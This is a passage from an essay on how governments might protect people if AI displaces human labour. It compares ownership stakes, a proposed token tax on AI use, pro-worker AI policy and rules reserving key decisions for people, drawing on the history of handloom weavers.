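People who could vote might be safer, as pensioners are today, especially if their country already had good institutions. *Margin Play* (2026), a study of oil exploration in Brazil, attributes the difference between Norway and Nigeria to institutions built before or alongside oil production. It also cites research by Hodler, Lechner and Raschky on 3,800 African districts, which found that natural resources brought greater benefits where institutions were stronger. Norway's example is encouraging, but Norway still needs its workers and taxes their wages, and no country has yet shown that democracy works when the state needs neither people's labour nor taxes on their wages.

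Kulveit and colleagues suggest other safeguards, including faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. An AI delegate could help somebody challenge a cut in benefits, but it could not make the government listen, so people would still need political rights.

The warning is a good reason to make support hard to cut, but not to withhold it, because people without an income would have even less influence.

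### Giving everyone a share

Autor and Kausik find that a falling labour share can raise wages, but warn that it may threaten democracy if workers own little capital. They point to mineral-rich countries, where labour's share of income is typically low and a monarch or a few oligarchs often hold power.

The United States has made a small start on wider ownership. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 provides $1,000 for an investment account for each eligible American child born between 2025 and 2028. If the money grew by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. At the same rate of return, that would yield $120 a year, whereas an income of $30,000 would require $600,000. Families can add their own savings, but poorer families would add less.

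Weavers could not have replaced their lost wages with shares either, because they could never have saved enough. A government could make up the shortfall by giving people much larger stakes than they could buy themselves, perhaps through a public fund. Unlike bargaining rights, those stakes would keep their value, and might gain value, if human labour were no longer needed.

They would not remove the dependence on the state, since owners need courts and police to protect their property. Somebody who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but in an economy without jobs they would have nothing to fall back on. Small shareholders would also need votes in the companies they owned if they wanted influence as well as income.

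### Taxing the use of AI

Governments raise much of their money from wages, so they could run short just when more people needed help. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly taxable earnings respond to tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46 per cent of GDP when labour receives 60 per cent of income to less than 10 per cent of GDP when labour receives 10 per cent of income.

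Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" to make up some of the loss. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. The tax would be a percentage of what a company bills a customer. It would go to the country where the customer used the AI, even if the company and its computers were elsewhere. This would make it harder for companies to avoid tax by moving profits abroad.

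The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If they could not verify it from outside, they would apply a standard rate based on average use. If that failed, they would inspect the system. Irwin and colleagues have not yet solved the problem of customers who run AI on their own computers. They also acknowledge that the countries with the leading AI companies might block the tax.

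A more basic weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues want to exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. As a business customer, a firm that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax, so it would have as much reason as before to replace them. The tax might fund benefits, but it would do little to protect jobs.

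Parliament never tried a tax on machines, so we can't tell from history whether one would have helped the weavers. If people were no longer needed as workers, a token tax could still raise money as long as they remained the main consumers. Irwin and colleagues do not extend their proposal to an economy in which AI also does most of the consuming.

### Steering AI towards new work

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want governments to encourage AI that makes human skills more valuable, such as tools for teachers, patent examiners and electricians' assistants. In their February 2026 report, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (summarised on the economics blog Conversable Economist), they argue that AI has to be nearly flawless to work alone, whereas a tool that helps an expert can be useful even if it makes mistakes.

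Governments already influence which technologies schools and hospitals adopt. A 2009 law offered American hospitals money to use electronic health records and penalised those that did not. In less than a decade, the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 per cent to almost all. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also want to change the American corporate tax code, which favours spending on machines over spending on training.

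New work on the railways and elsewhere probably helped British wages to recover, which supports their aim, but nobody built the railways to help weavers. Schneider and Vipond add that it is extremely difficult to predict which skills will be in demand after a major change in technology. Governments may do better to fund several kinds of tools and training than to concentrate on one occupation.

This approach works only while people can improve on what AI does alone. If AI became more reliable without human help, keeping a person involved would make a tool slower and possibly more dangerous. Steering could delay that point in some jobs, and the delay might be valuable, but it could not keep people necessary forever.

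### Reserving work and decisions for people

In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. The ban protects patients as well as therapists' jobs. As with India's handlooms, such a rule can protect jobs without making them pay well. Clients may also struggle to tell whether a person or an AI provided their therapy, just as saree buyers struggle to tell whether a saree was woven by hand.

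Reserving decisions for people is meant to keep them in control rather than in employment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI may do without permission and limiting its ownership of property. They expect these rules to work "mostly as stopgaps". The more money a company could make by ignoring a rule, the harder it would try to get round it. Countries with strict rules could also fall behind those without them, so governments would need to act together.

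The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that well-designed AI might make better decisions than people, who can be selfish and incompetent. This is a reasonable objection to requiring human approval for every decision. It is less persuasive for decisions about who holds power, such as changing election rules or using force against citizens, because a mistake there could remove the means of correcting it. Rules requiring human approval for these decisions would matter most if human labour were no longer needed. Officials would then need political reasons to enforce them, because they would have no economic ones.

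### Should protections come first?

Irwin and colleagues think governments must tax AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that the problem would develop slowly, so people could understand it better as it emerged and use powerful AI to help solve it. It also argues that acting now might produce laws aimed at the wrong problem.

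The weavers' history favors acting early, since a minimum rate had a much better chance in 1808 than in 1841. British workers did win the vote and secure unions long after the weavers' defeat, but by then growing industries needed them. If AI learned to do new kinds of work as quickly as they appeared, workers might not get a second chance like that.

Acting early is not enough, because a protection won while workers are strong can be lost once they are weak, unless somebody with power still has a reason to defend it. When the weavers tried to use an existing wage law in 1812, Parliament repealed the relevant clauses the next year.

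Tax rates and retraining programmes can wait for better evidence, because governments can adjust them as AI changes. Voting rights, union rights and widely shared ownership are more urgent, because people would need them to obtain everything else. The best time to make them difficult to repeal is while workers can still put serious pressure on a government with a general strike.
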